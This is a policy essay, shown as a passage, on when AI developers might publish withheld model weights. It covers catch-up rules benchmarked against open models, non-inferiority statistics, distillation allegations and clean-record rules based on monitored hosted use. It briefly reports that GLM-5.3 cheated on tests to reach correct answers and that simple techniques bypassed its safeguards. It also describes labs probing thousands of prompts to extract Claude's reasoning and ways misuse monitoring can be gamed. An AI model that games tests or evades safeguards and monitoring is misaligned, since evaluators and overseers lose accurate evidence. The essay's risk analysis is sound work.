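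A developer can't work out how far open models trail in hacking from how far they trail overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model overall but a four-month-old model in hacking. Epoch AI instead estimated a gap of about four months overall in early 2026 and six to seven months in hacking.

Even a hacking score may be too broad a measure. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and awards credit for each step towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious step, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An open model can therefore earn a lot of partial credit while still being far from able to take over a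 machine. If the developer is withholding a model because it can take over machines, it should compare models on that step alone.

For biology, the published evidence is harder to use. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes scores on more than a dozen measures for models from nine companies. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other. Such a test can't show whether one of them is better at harder work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) therefore tests models as agents, on tasks such as designing DNA fragments, programming laboratory robots and evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. It recommends suppressing the ability to evade these checks in every model and offering the other two abilities in tiers, so averaging the three scores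 would make little sense for a release decision. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 don't help either, because they measure how readily the model answers sensitive questions, not whether its answers are correct.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared Meta's coding model with three open models, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, on chemical and biological knowledge and on planning experiments. The coding model consistently scored at or below their level. According to the report, the tests don't cover every ability that could help in real-world use.

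### Testing the withheld model at its worst

Publishing a model's weights also gives people the means to make more dangerous versions of it. Tse and colleagues therefore consider testing after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. In this kind of testing, testers train the model further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The developer would switch off the filters, train the model to stop refusing requests, and train it on examples from the dangerous field. It would then connect the tools an expert would use, allow many attempts and keep the best result. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in roughly this way.

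Z.ai's own models show how much further training can add. GLM-5.3 is built on GLM-5.2's base model and owes all of its improvement to later training, according to the company's announcement, which Blanco quotes. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and by August further training had more than doubled its ExploitBench score, to 54.4%. Another group with similar skill and computing power could have started from the public weights. Few criminals have such resources, but some states do, and anyone who succeeded could share the resulting model.

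Most published tests are milder than this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* examined a "railfree" version of an OpenAI model, one without refusals. That shows the knowledge the model already has, but not what more training could add. CAISI left the trained refusals in place in every model it tested.

The open model used for comparison should get the same treatment, because attackers can fine-tune it too. AISI notes that it probably underestimated open models slightly, since it didn't look for the best way to run each one. If testers work harder on the withheld model, they will overstate its advantage, and the developer may keep useful weights closed longer than necessary. Working harder on the open model is more dangerous, because the developer could then publish a model whose full ability nobody had seen.

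### How close is close enough

Two models rarely score exactly the same, so the developer needs a margin, which is the largest advantage for the withheld model that it would accept. It also has to allow for chance variation in the scores. It can do both with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The developer subtracts the open model's pass rate from the withheld model's and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference, a range of values for the true advantage that are reasonably compatible with the results. It publishes the weights only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

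CAISI's July 2026 results are an example. Suppose Anthropic had promised to open Claude Opus 4.8 once an open model came within 10 percentage points of its score, and GLM-5.2 was the candidate. The intervals in the table are calculated from CAISI's published standard errors.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Advantage of Opus 4.8 (95% interval) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97.1% | 98.6% | −1.5 (−4.3 to 1.3) | Yes |
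| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90.9% | 91.4% | −0.5 (−6.0 to 5.0) | Yes |
| Olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 79.5% | 74.5% | 5.0 (−3.3 to 13.3) | No |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 48.4% | 39.3% | 9.1 (0.9 to 17.3) | No |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 38.1% | 21.4% | 16.7 (13.9 to 19.5) | No |

GLM-5.2 easily matches Opus 4.8 in mathematics and clearly falls short in exploit development. The olympiad result is less certain, because the interval for the difference includes both zero and a 13-point lead for Opus 4.8. An ordinary significance test would find no difference, but that is weak evidence that the models match, especially when the test is small, and a developer might mistake it for proof.

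The non-inferiority test also gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, because noise widens the confidence interval and makes a match harder to declare. Noise has the opposite effect under Epoch AI's definition of catching up, which only requires an open model to come out ahead in 5% of random samples.

### How wide the interval is with 70 tasks

Suppose that a withheld model and an open model each solve 42 of AISI's 70 tasks, or 60%. If p and q are the two pass rates and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

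√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

which here comes to 8.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −16 to +16. With a 10-point margin, the developer could not publish even though the scores are identical.

Comparing the models task by task is more precise, because the same tasks are easy or hard for both. The uncertainty comes only from tasks that exactly one of the models solves. If only the withheld model solves b of the n tasks, only the open model solves c, and b and c are similar, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is roughly √(b + c)/n.

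| Withheld model | Open model | How the developer compares them | 95% interval, in points | Below 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 | 42 of 70 | Totals only | −16 to 16 | No |
| 35 of 70 | 42 of 70 | Totals only | −26 to 6 | Yes |
| 42 of 70 | 42 of 70 | Task by task (b = 6, c = 6) | −9.7 to 9.7 | Yes |
| 43 of 70 | 42 of 70 | Task by task (b = 7, c = 6) | −8.7 to 11.5 | No |

A single extra task changes the decision in the last two rows, so 70 tasks are barely enough even with the better method. If the developer compares only totals, it needs about 380 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing when the models are equal, and about 1,500 if the margin is five points. AISI's five attempts per task reduce the effect of luck somewhat, but they can't replace more tasks, because a model that lacks a skill will tend to fail all five. The hardest tasks are the most worrying, and there are only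 eight. If each model solved four, the interval would extend roughly 49 points in each direction.

The margin must also depend on how often the models succeed. If the 410 attempts that Blanco reports for each model were independent, the 56 working exploits from Mythos Preview and the 50 from GLM-5.3 give Mythos Preview an advantage of 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −3.1 to 6.1. The top of that interval is well below a 10-point margin. But GLM-5.3 succeeded only 12% of the time, so a six-point advantage would mean about 50% more exploits, and a 10-point advantage would mean nearly twice as many. For tasks on which success is rare, the developer should set the margin as a ratio.

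Statistics can't show how large an advantage is harmless, so the developer could ask security experts to look at the tasks that only the withheld model solved. If those tasks include complete takeovers of well-defended machines, the developer has good reason not to publish the weights, regardless of the confidence interval.

### Which open models count

A catch-up rule should count an open model only from the day people can download its weights, not from its announcement. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until then, nobody outside the company could check the model's benchmark results.

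Hardware matters if the comparator needs much more of it than the withheld model. K3.1 Pro's predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi describes the new model as "3T-class". At one byte per parameter, the predecessor's files would take up about 2.8 terabytes, more than five times as much as those of Grok 2, which needs eight large graphics processors. K3.1 Pro could be a fair substitute for another model of that size, but it would be a poor one for a model that runs on a single graphics card, because publishing the smaller model would give amateurs something they can't run today. Amateurs can narrow this difference by renting the larger model from a hosting company, but the host could cut them off.

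A restrictive licence shouldn't disqualify a comparator, since criminals can ignore it. But such a licence makes opening the withheld model more valuable, because law-abiding companies and researchers may not be free to use the comparator. A comparator's refusals rarely disqualify it either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

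If an open model lacks the tools to operate the software an attack requires, it can't substitute for a model that has them, at least for a while. Testers also need to be able to run the open model properly. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability therefore came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider confidence interval than their estimates for other models.

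Some developers also weaken the ability in question before they publish a model. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found it level with Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Both models used the same agent software and hacking tools, and AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). This is close to a catch-up test for one named model. It is good evidence about attacking networks, but it would not justify opening a model withheld for its skill at writing exploits, because Moonshot had reduced that ability in K3.1 Pro.

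A good score can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that tests by the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to reach some correct answers. Testers should read the records of successful runs and discard such answers. Demonstrations on real software are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

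### How many matches, and for how long

One open model is enough to give attackers a capability, so in principle one match should be enough to open the withheld model. But a match may be mistaken, which is a reason to require two. Suppose ten open models all trail the withheld one by exactly the margin. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so if their results are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. Requiring a second match from another developer also guards against cheating or a model that suits one test unusually well, but it lengthens the wait. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5, so a developer that required two matches would still have been waiting in December.

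The match should also last long enough for outsiders to examine it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. CAISI's assessment came out on September 17, Anthropic's on September 29 and Epoch AI's on October 16. Pogorelec reported the cheating on October 30, about nine weeks after the release. A 30-day wait would have ended before most of this evidence appeared, while a 90-day wait would have covered all of it.

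### Comparisons in existing rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lets developers do less assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the two that would increase the risk, and the developer must know the reference model well enough to judge. Checking each benchmark separately is better than comparing averages. But the Code's test is for deciding how much assessment a model needs, not whether its weights may be public. It also requires the reference model to pose an acceptable risk, whereas a catch-up rule can use a dangerous open model as the comparator because attackers already have it.

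The Code's security rules are closer to the catch-up rule. Under these rules, a developer does not have to protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

A US export rule of January 2025 used a similar comparison. It would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but exempted models less powerful than the best open model. Because the rule compared overall power, it would have exempted a closed model that was weaker overall but far ahead at one dangerous task. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it applied.

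In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote a framework for Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. It sorts open releases into three tiers by comparing them with the best closed models. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model level with the frontier needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below it needs only simplified tests. The framework gives no figure for "well below". The tiers determine how much checking a model gets, but whether the developer may publish it depends on a separate judgement of the remaining risk. That judgement puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and the release is suspended if the zone is red.

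Comparing a withheld model with the best closed models can make its release look safer than it is. Suppose the model is two months behind the best closed model and two months ahead of the best open one. It adds nothing new compared with the closed model, but publishing it would give attackers two months of progress that they could not otherwise download. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy avoids this problem in its lowest tier, which covers only models weaker than the strongest open ones.

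## How the catch-up rule can trigger itself

A developer can influence the result even if it compares its withheld model only with open ones. Other developers may have trained those open models on answers from its hosted service, and any model it publishes joins the open models that its next one is compared with. Other developers' decisions also affect the result, especially if they are all waiting for someone else to publish first.

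### Learning from a hosted model

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same if it can collect enough answers from a hosted model. If the competitor then publishes the student's weights, the teacher's developer has helped to create the substitute that triggers its own catch-up rule.

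In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

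In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, about 850 each. The prompts made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic says the transcripts helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

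The White House took up the accusation in April, when a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed foreign entities based mainly in China without naming any companies (Defense One, 2026). On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reports that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Three US security agencies repeated the claim on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies and called distillation "the critical core" of their model development.

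Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin had already denied such rumours on July 21 and credited K3's performance to an original architecture, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), quotes another employee, Randy Xia, joking in reply to Kratsios that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. Xia gave the release dates as July 1 for Fable and July 15 for K3. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the American claims unfounded in September, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond.

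Xia's joke is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 out of Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot added some of them near the end, since developers usually use such data after the long first stage of training. Researchers also disagreed about whether the timing ruled out distillation. But the agencies' advisory also has problems. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone could download.

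### How much of the catching up is copying?

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but nobody has published a measurement of that share. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check the claim against its logs.

Some people with no obvious reason to favor Moonshot think distillation explains little of K3's performance. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked the model's release but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, as 李 reports. According to *正听* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), the American researcher Nathan Lambert considers Chinese companies as good at building large models as the leading American ones. Moonshot's technical report describes architectural changes that the company says made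 K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

The April memo had argued that distilled models appear to match their teachers only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested this on ten hacking scenarios built around unpublished vulnerabilities, including an account takeover at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly copied. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and CAISI later judged even GLM-5.2 only about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Still, a distilled model that outperforms its teacher on private problems has gained some ability from another source, or has become better at using what it learned from the teacher.

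Only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports seeing no attempts to distil it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to it at writing exploits within about twenty weeks, which is within the usual lag. Z.ai apparently didn't need to copy Mythos Preview and may have learned from public models instead. The agencies allege that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which rivalled Mythos Preview at hacking. Restricting one model therefore keeps its outputs away from competitors, but they can still learn from slightly weaker models that the same developer or its rivals sell to everyone.

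Filtering out dangerous requests doesn't solve this either. In Anthropic's own experiments, distilling a frontier model's general reasoning into a student model could improve the student at biological or hacking tasks, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The frontier model's safeguards don't carry over to the student.

A distilled model should still count as a match, because an attacker who can download it has the capability however its developer got it. Suppose open developers would need ten months to match a withheld model on their own, but distilling the hosted model cuts this to six. Publishing the weights in month six then adds little risk. But hosting the model made an open match available four months earlier, and a developer that calculates marginal risk only in month six will leave those months out. It should count them when it decides how widely to host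 the model.

### Small steps add up

Tse and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases even when each release looks acceptable. The catch-up rule is especially prone to this because each model it opens raises the baseline for judging the next.

Suppose a developer may publish a model if its expected harm is at most 3% greater than that of the most dangerous model already open, and ten releases in a row each use the whole margin. The last column shows what would happen if expected harm also had to stay within 10% of its starting level.

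| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start | Within 10% of the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | Yes |
| 3 | 3% | 9% | Yes |
| 4 | 3% | 13% | No |
| 10 | 3% | 34% | No |

After 24 such releases, the expected harm would have doubled. No single release would have broken the rule.

Real margins would probably be wider than this, because tests can't reliably detect such small differences. With the non-inferiority test described earlier, a margin of three percentage points would require about 4,200 tasks. With a ten-point margin, the best open model could go from solving 20% of the dangerous tasks to 90% in seven releases. Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep. Each new drug is only slightly worse than the last, until an approved drug may be hardly better than a placebo. One precaution is to keep comparing new drugs with the best established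 treatment.

A single company could set off this whole series of releases by itself. If it has ten withheld models, each 3% more dangerous than the one before, publishing the weakest makes the next one eligible, and it could open all ten in an afternoon. Requiring each match to stand for 90 days would stretch this to over two years. Requiring matches from two other developers would prevent it, unless those developers were releasing their own models in the same way.

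Developers already judge their models against one another's releases. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other open models before publishing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The paper also reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. Meta then compared its coding model with gpt-oss-120b, and the coding model scored no higher. The standard therefore didn't rise at that step, but it could have if Meta had allowed a margin above gpt-oss-120b's score.

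One remedy is an absolute ceiling, such as a rule against publishing any model that can take over a well-defended computer unaided, whatever others have released. DeepSeek's red lines work this way, as does the red zone in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai. But if a rival publishes a model above the ceiling, keeping a similar model closed achieves little. Making an exception for this case would bring back the relative rule and its drift.

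Another remedy is to compare every release with the models that were open on one fixed date, so that the margin applies to the total increase instead of restarting with each release. But a baseline from January 2026 would be out of date by 2028, when defenders may have fixed many of the flaws that made the older models dangerous. The developer would have to move the date occasionally, and should do so only after checking that defences have improved, not merely because other models have. Zhang also points out that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Without one, the company most eager to release its model will choose the latest date.

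### When everyone waits for someone else

If every developer follows a catch-up rule with no margin, today's best open model will remain the best open model indefinitely, because no better model has an open match. Each company can truthfully say it is willing to publish as soon as another does.

In practice one developer usually publishes first, and the rule leaves that decision to the least cautious. If ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe to open, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A catch-up rule then allows the developers who judged correctly to publish as well.

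Their releases would add less risk than the first, but the added risk could still be more than slight, because one of the nine models might run on much cheaper hardware or be easier to train further. But if the first developer was right and the model was safe, the others' caution has only delayed something useful. A catch-up rule treats both cases the same because it depends on whether a model is open, not on whether opening it was wise.

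The rule therefore also needs to let a developer open its weights first, based on its own evidence. DeepSeek's policy does this through the safety margin it requires for frontier models. Judging that margin is harder than comparing a model with existing ones, but someone has to do it before any comparison is possible.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to safeguards once a model reaches dangerous capabilities. Some let the developer loosen these safeguards if a rival doesn't match them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.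 It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

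The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards burden legitimate users and achieve little if attackers can switch to a careless competitor. A company that publishes its conditions for relaxing safeguards is also easier to hold to account than one that quietly drops a promise. The case against the clauses is that they weaken the pressure on the careless competitor, which no longer has to fear looking worse than everyone else. They also let a company under commercial pressure decide whether its rival's behaviour excuses its own. Zhang notes that competition already discourages individual developers from holding back, and that nobody knows whether the frameworks' commitments would survive real pressure.

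OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits the damage. If every company kept to it, the clauses could let safeguards fall towards the level of the least careful developer, but not below it. The clauses are also less dangerous for hosted models than for weights, because a company that relaxes a filter in response to a rival's release can restore it the next day if the rival withdraws the model or turns out to have exaggerated.

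### Setting off one's own trigger

A developer that wants to publish its withheld model can help trigger the catch-up rule. It could pay an outside group to build an open model that does well on the agreed tests, or publish a small specialised model of its own as the comparator. It could also make little effort to stop competitors from distilling the withheld model. The easiest method is to announce that a rival's open model has caught up, citing the one benchmark on which it has. No company is known to have done any of this to satisfy a catch-up rule, though few have had a reason to.

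A catch-up rule could exclude any open model that the developer built, funded or supplied with computing power or training data. The drawback is that an excluded model is as useful to attackers as any other. But if the capability really has spread, an independent developer will probably match it within months, so the exclusion would mostly just delay the release. The developer of the withheld model should have to disclose its investments in open developers and its computing deals with them, since outsiders can see who published a model more easily than who paid for it.

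Unauthorised distillation is harder to deal with. If distilled models don't count towards the catch-up rule, a developer that wants to keep its weights closed can dismiss nearly every Chinese open model by alleging that it is a copy, and there is too little public evidence to settle whether it is. But counting them gives a developer that wants to publish a reason to guard its service poorly. Counting them is still better, because they are real substitutes and an auditor can examine how the developer guards its service. Anthropic describes one lab that tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. An auditor could ask a developer to explain why it had left such requests unblocked for months.

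## A clean record in hosted use as the trigger

Under the clean-record rule, a developer opens the weights after enough hosted use without serious misuse, regardless of competitors' models, distilled or not. OpenAI did something close to this in 2019 with GPT-2.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It trained the model in four sizes and published the smallest first.

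| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for people building detectors |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's texts |

In August OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but warned that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a research partner's findings, could change the plan. The last stage therefore depended on an informal clean-record rule. OpenAI didn't specify how much misuse would stop the release.

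*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and defence officials. Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the news coverage, but few had explicit plans and most seemed to understand little about the technology. These discussions had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

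Watching forums works best for amateurs and small-time spammers. Solaiman and colleagues thought that well-resourced groups, such as state-backed hackers, were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2. These groups are the hardest to observe, and OpenAI couldn't devote significant resources to watching them, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Its fairly clean record therefore came almost entirely from the less dangerous groups.

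OpenAI was also watching smaller open versions, not a hosted copy of the model it was withholding. People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI had no logs and couldn't tell how many people used it or for what. One advantage was that people used the smaller versions under the same conditions as they would use the largest, with no filter to get past and no account to lose. But a small model can have a clean record because it isn't good enough to be worth misusing. Tests at Cornell University made this less of a concern for GPT-2. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version's texts a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's 6.72 and the largest version's 6.91. The last increase was so small that experience with the 774-million version was a reasonable guide to the largest.

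By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling then trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how they published the weights before OpenAI did. OpenAI's last release would therefore have been easy to justify under a catch-up rule too. OpenAI (2024) wrote in a comment to NTIA that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish. But a substitute was already public, so it is hard to tell how much the clean record mattered.

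### Writing the rule for a hosted model

A modern clean-record rule would cover the withheld model itself. The developer of a model with strong hacking skills might promise to publish the weights after 10 million sessions of programming and security work, spread over at least six months of general sale. The promise would apply only if neither the developer nor an outside investigator found a session in which the model substantially helped a serious attack. An incident would restart the count. The developer would also have to wait 90 days after the last session, since attacks are often discovered late.

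The definition of an incident matters most. If only completed attacks count, the record stays clean when someone obtains a working exploit and saves it for later, but counting every suspicious request would make a popular service fail the test in its first week. A reasonable middle course is to count any session in which the model gave a user help that would materially advance a serious crime and that the user couldn't easily have found elsewhere, whether or not the crime took place. Someone with the right expertise has to judge this case by case.

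Restarting the count is better than disqualifying the model permanently. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had caught several state-backed hacking groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If one such case ruled out publication forever, GPT-4's weights would have to stay closed even though anyone can now download much better models.

The trial's users should resemble the people who would download the weights. Fifty selected companies could run ten million sessions without revealing how criminals would use the model. Including anonymous customers and customers from many countries makes the trial more informative but riskier.

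If the developer keeps its filters on during hosted use, a clean record may only show that the filters work, and nobody will have to use them once the weights are public. Switching them off for the public would give a better test but could cause the harm the developer is trying to avoid. A safer option is to keep the filters on and count the requests they block. The developer could run those requests through an unfiltered copy of the model on an isolated machine and ask experts whether the answers would have helped. An answer that would have helped substantially should count as an incident, because the person who asked could have got it from the open weights.

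Somebody also has to search for misuse. Automated classifiers can scan every session, but investigators need to follow up suspicious accounts over weeks and compare them with reports from victims. Sessions that the developer has promised not to store shouldn't count towards the ten million, since nobody can check them later.

There is no standard length for such a trial. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks to several years. OpenAI told NTIA that it learned about the misuse of GPT-3-level models over several years of hosting them. A longer trial also gives thieves more time to steal the weights. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion before the planned release of the weights, which leaked after 12 days.

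### What a record with no incidents can prove

Let n be the number of sessions, r the share of them that involve serious misuse, and d the chance that the search detects any one misuse session. Each session then has a chance of rd of being both misuse and detected. If the sessions are independent, the chance of detecting nothing in all n of them is

(1 − rd)^n ≈ e^(−nrd)

To find the highest misuse rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, nrd must be about 3. The 95% upper bound on the misuse rate is therefore

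r ≈ 3/(nd)

With 10 million sessions and a detection probability of 5%, the bound is six misuse sessions per million. The 10 million sessions could therefore include 60 misuse sessions, and the developer may have missed all of them.

| Sessions without a detected incident | Chance of detecting each misuse session | Upper bound per million sessions | Upper bound on misuse sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
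| 1 million | 5% | 60 | 60 |
| 10 million | 5% | 6 | 60 |
| 100 million | 5% | 0.6 | 60 |
| 10 million | 1% | 30 | 300 |
| 10 million | 50% | 0.6 | 6 |

More use lowers the rate of misuse that a clean record can't rule out, but not the number of cases. If 60 misuse sessions took place and each had a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95^60, or about 5%, regardless of the total number of sessions. A developer could add ninety million homework sessions and still be unable to rule out 60 cases of serious misuse. Only better detection lowers that number. For most products the rate would be more useful, but the number of cases matters more when a single successful misuse could do great damage.

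The assumption of independence favours the developer, because attackers come back and a disguise that evades the monitoring once will probably evade it again. Suppose the monitoring detects 5% of attackers and never detects the rest, however often they return. A clean record is then consistent with about 60 attackers rather than 60 sessions, which would be 3,000 sessions if each attacker used the model 50 times.

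The developer also has to measure d. It can hire testers to misuse the service covertly, without telling the monitoring staff, and count how many of those sessions the staff catch. If they catch 10 of 200, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%, which puts the upper bound between 33 and 110 sessions. The true d could be lower still, because a professional criminal may hide better than a hired tester. OpenAI had no estimate of d for its forum monitoring in 2019 and no count of sessions, so nobody can calculate a bound for GPT-2.

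### From a watched service to open weights

Even with excellent detection, a clean record in hosted use may not predict how people will use open weights. People who run the model themselves escape the developer's filters, bans and logs, and they can train it further, which the hosted record doesn't cover. Serious attackers may also have avoided the service because they knew that the developer was watching. Some attackers do use monitored services, as state-backed hackers did with GPT-4, but OpenAI pointed out that it could not have disrupted their work if they had been running the model on their own hardware. A bad record is more informative than a clean one, because people who misuse a model despite monitoring would almost certainly misuse it without any.

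### How to keep a record clean

A developer that wants to publish the weights can make a clean record more likely without making the model safer, for example by choosing harmless customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. The board's main purpose is to bring in a wider range of uses, but it would also protect auditors, who might otherwise worry about losing access if they published unflattering results. Under a clean-record rule, the board could ensure that the trial includes people the developer would prefer to avoid.

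Very strict filters have a similar effect. The developer can block nearly all security questions during the trial, report no incidents, and then publish a model that answers them. The developer loses most of this benefit if blocked requests are counted too.

The easiest way for a developer to keep a clean record is to search badly for misuse. A rule that demands zero incidents rewards this, because hiring more investigators makes the developer more likely to find one. When a search finds one incident, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. A developer that detects half of all misuse and finds one case can therefore put an upper bound of about 9.5 on the number of misuse sessions, while one that detects 5% and finds none can only put the bound at 60. The first developer has much better evidence that misuse is rare, but a zero-incident rule would let only the second release its weights. The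 trigger should therefore be a low enough upper bound on misuse sessions, with d measured by outsiders, and the developer should still have to explain any incident it finds.

A developer can keep its record clean by defining "incident" narrowly, even if its search for incidents is good. It could count only attacks that end in a conviction, or only those that cause injuries. It could also call a case "under investigation" until the weights have been released. An unresolved investigation should therefore stop the release, and the rule should set a time limit so that an investigation can't stay open for years.

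A developer that prefers to keep its weights closed can cheat in the other direction by counting every successful attempt to bypass a filter as an incident, which guarantees that a model with millions of users never qualifies. Publishing the definition of an incident at launch, before anyone knows what the search will find, makes both kinds of cheating harder.

### Threat reports

Outsiders who can't audit the logs depend on what developers publish or report to governments. Several companies publish threat reports describing how people have misused their models. These reports can prove that misuse occurred, but they can't establish a clean record, because the company decides which cases to include. They also come late; Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, described a distillation campaign that had begun in May.

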